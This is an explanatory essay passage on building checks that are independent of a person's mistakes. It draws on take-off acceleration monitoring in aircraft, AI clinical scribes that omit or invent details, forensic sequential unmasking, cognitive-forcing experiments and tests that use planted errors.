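The surest protection against a person's mistake is to get the same fact from a source that doesn't depend on that person. For example, if a crew enters too low a weight for a plane, sensors can detect before takeoff that it is accelerating more slowly than it would at that weight. Other remedies are to give the AI an original recording, temporarily withhold the person's conclusion, or change what the person does before and after seeing the AI's answer. Several of these introduce new errors.

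### Measuring the plane

*Take-off performance monitoring system* (2018), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, pointed out that crews still judged acceleration by feel, which can vary greatly from one take-off to the next. Airbus' *Takeoff Surveillance & Monitoring Functions* describes a system that measures the plane's acceleration and, from 30 knots, compares it with the expected figure. If the two differ by more than 15% when the plane reaches 90 knots, a red warning appears while the crew can still stop safely.

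If a crew enters 262.9 tonnes in every system but the plane weighs 361.9 tonnes, it accelerates about 27% more slowly than expected at the same thrust, ignoring drag. That is enough to trigger the warning, but smaller errors would pass, because the plane has to weigh about 18% more than the entered figure to cross the threshold.

In the real Emirates accident, the flight computer had the correct weight. If the system had calculated the expected acceleration from that weight and the reduced thrust, the slow acceleration might have looked normal. Another Airbus check suits that accident better. It warns the crew if the take-off speeds they enter are too close to the stall speed, which depends on weight.

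Some of Airbus's checks still depend heavily on the crew. One uses the weight, thrust and flap setting the crew entered to calculate how much runway the plane needs. It later uses the plane's real position and fuel quantity, but if the crew entered too low a weight for the loaded plane without fuel, the calculated distance will still be too short.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) estimated how much each type of check could help. In EASA's *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025), its staff reviewed 118 accidents and incidents between 1998 and 2023 and judged which ones each check could have prevented:

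| What the system checks | Cases it could have prevented |
|---|---|
| Figures and settings entered by the crew | 35 (30%) |
| The plane's position at the start of take-off | 61 (52%) |
| Acceleration during take-off | 50 (42%) |
| At least one of the above | 105 (89%) |
| Weight and balance, measured by onboard sensors | 17 (14%) |

These are hindsight judgements, not trial results. Onboard weighing scores low partly because 55 of the cases involved the wrong runway, the wrong starting point or a temporary runway restriction. The figure is still surprisingly low, because crews entered too low a take-off weight in 31 cases.

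In eight cases, the plane's balance differed from the loadsheet, for example because passengers or cargo were not where the loadsheet had them. Only weighing would have helped, because the loadsheet was wrong and comparing the crew's figures with it would not have revealed the error.

EASA proposed requiring the first two checks on new large aircraft, and acceleration monitoring on the bigger transport types. It estimated that development would cost about €8 million for a manufacturer's first airliner type, with almost no extra cost per plane because the checks run as software. The proposed requirement left out weighing systems, which usually need sensors in the landing gear. Engineers have tried to build these systems since the 1940s, but early users such as KLM and Lufthansa found them unreliable, and operators often removed them or switched them off. The standards for take-off monitoring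 were still in preparation in March 2026, when RTCA's *Meeting #10 Calling Notice* (2026) invited members to another working meeting.

A measurement can also rely on bad data. Airbus warns that an outdated runway database can cause false alerts or prevent a real one. If construction has temporarily shortened a runway, the pilots may know this from a notice while the software still uses the full length.

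### Giving the AI the recording

In a clinic, a recording of the consultation can play a similar role. Suppose the woman with the headache mentions her blood thinner, but the clinician doesn't write it down. An AI with the recording could still learn about it. If nobody mentions the drug, the recording won't help.

Many clinics use AI scribes, which turn conversations into notes. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes the usual process, in which speech recognition produces a transcript and a language model writes the note from it. A misheard drug name or dose in the transcript can therefore end up in the note.

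A small comparison shows both the benefit and the risk. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, researchers rated 18 pairs of notes, each made up of a clinician's note and an AI note for the same appointment. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 vs. 3.94 out of 5) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 vs. 4.83).

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written from 142 consultations. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Many of the failures concerned allergies and medicines, and some notes contained invented patient names or dates of birth. Two of the scribes also reported physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible, yet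 the scribe's note included an examination section describing the patient's rash.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied some of the missing identities. Excluding invented identities and dates, the failure rate was 24.8%.

AI scribes also leave things out. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Fox and colleagues report a pilot in which physicians evaluated 356 AI-drafted notes from their own clinics, 18% of which had accidental omissions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) explains that omissions are hard to correct because a clinician has to remember the conversation to notice them, whereas a false statement is on the page and can be deleted.

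A check can also depend on another AI's output. If an AI scribe writes a note from a transcript and a second AI checks the note against the same transcript, the check will miss a 15 mg dose misheard as 50 mg because the note and transcript match. A better check would use the original audio or compare the transcript with something the clinician wrote separately.

A sound recording also leaves out whatever nobody says aloud. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, had ten pharmacists wear camera glasses during simulated interviews about patients' medicines. An AI model then filled in 2,160 details from 100 interviews, once from video with sound and once from sound alone:

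| Result | Sound only | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|
| All details correct | 81% | 98% |
| Medicine name correct | 80% | 98% |
| Strength and form correct | 28% | 97% |
| Reason for taking it correct | 99% | 99% |
| Details missing | 358 | 10 |
| Details wrong | 52 | 36 |

The camera helped most with strength and form, which appear on the packet. It made no difference with the reason for taking a medicine, which people say aloud. Real patients may not bring their packets, though. The researchers had also refined the AI's instructions using only video, which may have disadvantaged the sound-only version.

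Some of the remaining errors could be dangerous. In one case the AI recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies, and it sometimes wrote down the wrong combination drug. The system kept image frames and a transcript so a pharmacist could check its work. Recording also reduces privacy, especially on video, and some patients may refuse it.

### Asking for missing facts

When no recording exists, software can compare the note with a list of facts needed for the type of case and prompt the clinician for any that are missing. Penda's alerts improved records this way, although visits took longer in the first study.

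A prompt can't verify that the clinician asked the patient. If it offers a "no blood thinners" box, a busy clinician may tick it from memory, which could replace a gap in the note with a false statement. An empty field for the patient's medicines takes longer to complete but is harder to fill in without asking. A link to pharmacy records would be better still, because it could show a recent supply of the drug regardless of what the clinician typed.

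### Showing the evidence before the conclusion

Forensic scientists have developed a method called linear sequential unmasking to keep a conclusion from influencing how people read the evidence. Before seeing the suspect's print, a fingerprint examiner studies the crime-scene print, marks its features and records whether it is clear enough to use. After seeing the suspect's print, the examiner may revise those markings within limits, but must document the changes. Information such as a confession comes later, or not at all if the comparison doesn't require it.

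It matters whether an examiner marks a smudged print before or after seeing the suspect's print, because a smudge leaves room for interpretation. An examiner who already has the suspect's print in view may look for matching ridges and find them in the smudge. In NIST's test, markings made with the true match in view helped the software considerably. In a real case the suspect may be innocent, and marking the smudge with the suspect's print in view could then produce a false match.

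Itiel Dror, who worked on the study of fingerprint candidate lists, has since promoted an expanded version. *Shining a Light on Black Box Studies* (2022), a page from CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, lists it as a general way to improve decisions, not only comparisons between two samples.

A designer could apply the same order to an AI check. The AI would first answer from the woman's symptoms, medicines and test results, without the word "migraine", and the software would save that answer. The AI would then receive the clinician's diagnosis and answer again, and the clinician would see both answers. If the AI suggested a bleed at first and a migraine after seeing the diagnosis, the clinician would have a reason to look again that the second answer alone would not provide.

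Information that could bias a check is easier to withhold from an AI than from a person. An examiner who has heard about a confession can't forget it, but software can start a new session in which the model has never seen the diagnosis.

The evidence for this design is indirect. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, most models named the correct diagnosis less often after seeing a misleading list, so saving the first answer would preserve some diagnoses that the models later drop. Telling a model that the clinician might be wrong also helped, though less with the most dangerous suggestions. Neither result shows what a clinician would do with two conflicting answers.

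Hiding the diagnosis also doesn't remove its influence on the note, because the clinician's suspicion will have shaped which facts they included. Hiding it works best when the check uses a recording or original test results.

### Having the person answer first

The order matters for the person too, because a pharmacist who sees a green light before looking at the pills may never form an independent opinion. Having the pharmacist commit to an answer first prevents this and leaves a record of what they thought without help.

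The best-known experiment on this is from before the current generation of AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, gave suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines these last three designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing:

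| Ingredient identified correctly | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants found the systems with forcing more complex and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a pharmacy that introduces such a step should expect complaints.

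Answering before seeing the AI's answer protects a person who is right from an AI that is wrong, but it helps much less when the person is wrong and the AI agrees. The students in the mental rotation experiment always answered first, and when the AI confirmed a wrong answer, they usually kept it.

In that situation, the person has to recheck the evidence when the AI agrees, which is when a second look seems least necessary. Reopening every approved bottle would take up most of the time the check saves. In the earlier example where all wrong fills were swaps between look-alikes, about one approved bottle in 4,700 was wrong. If products with a close look-alike made up 10% of orders, reopening only those approvals would still be tedious, but it would find about one wrong bottle for every 470 opened.

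The person taking the second look also needs a specific task. Manzey and colleagues found that people can open the right readings without taking them in, so clicking a button marked "I have checked" is weak evidence that someone did. A pharmacy could ask the pharmacist to type the letters and numbers on the tablet before seeing the order. The software would then compare two separate readings. This might work well for distinguishing two strengths with different imprints, but it would need testing, and it wouldn't catch an order that was wrong from the start.

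### What the AI loses

Withholding a person's input protects a check from that person's errors, but it also removes knowledge that only that person has. The pilots may know about the shortened runway. A clinician may have seen a patient walk unsteadily into the room, which a sound recording would not capture.

The loss can be large. In NIST's fingerprint test, adding the examiner's markings to the image raised the success rate of NEC's software by about nine percentage points. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, expert input raised the models' scores far more than misleading input lowered them, although some of that gain came from copying.

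A check matters most when the clinician is wrong, and in those cases including the clinician's conclusion does harm. The argument for including everything would be a good one for a system meant to give the best possible answer.

Separating observations from conclusions avoids much of the conflict. A clinician can give the AI "she walked unsteadily" at the start and hold back "migraine" until later. The distinction isn't always clear, since a word like "anxious" is partly observation and partly interpretation. An experienced clinician's sense that a patient looks very ill may also be valuable, even if the clinician can't give a reason for it.

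Sequential disclosure lets the AI use such impressions later, and comparing its new answer with the saved first one shows what they changed. A change prompted by a new finding from the clinician may well be an improvement, but if the clinician adds only an opinion, the AI's agreement shouldn't count for much.

### A test with known errors

To find out whether any of these designs works, researchers can plant mistakes and count how many survive. For a clinic, they could record 600 consultations between real clinicians and actors, whose medical details the researchers know. They would prepare a correct note for each and then put one error into half of the notes:

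- 100 notes would leave out an important fact, such as a blood thinner.
- 100 would contain a wrong but plausible number, such as 85 kilograms for 58.
- 100 would reach a wrong diagnosis from correct findings.

The AI would check every case three times in separate sessions, once with the recording alone, once with the note alone, and once with both. In the recording-only session, the AI would reach its own conclusions, and software would compare them with the note. Clinicians would then review the notes with one of the three AI outputs or with no AI. The researchers would assign these conditions at random and show each clinician each case only once. The clinicians would record one decision before seeing the AI's output and another afterwards.

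For each condition, the researchers would report three results:

| Result | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Human errors caught | Notes with a planted error in which the AI flags that error ÷ all notes with a planted error |
| False alarms | Correct notes that the AI flags ÷ all correct notes |
| Final human decision | Share of wrong notes that clinicians correct, and share of correct notes that they make worse |

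Studies comparing these designs should report each type of error separately. An AI with only the note would probably miss most omissions, while one with the recording could catch them unless it misheard the drug's name. An AI with both might catch the most errors overall but accept more of the wrong diagnoses. With 100 errors of each type, a catch rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. With 20 of each type, the margin would be about 20 points, too wide to tell most designs apart.

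The planted errors should come from records of real mistakes, because invented ones may be easier to catch. Fox and colleagues wrote some consultations with traps for the scribes, and 18.3% of the resulting notes had a verified failure, compared with 43.4% of the notes from consultations that real clinicians recorded with actors.

Researchers also need a fixed standard for what counts as a false alarm, since a flag on a "correct" note might point to a real problem that nobody planted. When Fox and colleagues instructed the same AI reviewer to apply a lenient standard instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

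To study how people defend their own mistakes, researchers would need a task hard enough for participants to make natural errors, as in the mental rotation experiment. Planting an error in someone else's note wouldn't work. Researchers could then use the first recorded decision to find the people who were wrong before the AI agreed with them.

People may also be more alert in a test where half the notes are wrong. Hiding a few test cases in ordinary work avoids this problem. CSAFE reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center inserted 376 prints into 144 blind cases over two years. The laboratory examined 20,494 prints in 2018 alone. Such tests take effort to organise, because the cases must look real and the laboratory must keep the results from being reported as genuine findings. A pharmacy would similarly have to make sure a planted wrong bottle never reached a patient.

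Overall AI accuracy can't replace these results, because correct cases dominate it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes contain an error. Check A approves everything, while Check B flags 40 of the wrong notes and 40 of the correct ones:

| Result | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Human errors caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 of 950 | 40 of 950 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |

Check B could have a high catch rate and still reduce the number of errors clinicians correct. Suppose clinicians working without AI would have corrected 25 of the 50 wrong notes. With Check B, they act on only half of its 40 correct flags and trust its approval of the other ten wrong notes, so they correct only 20.
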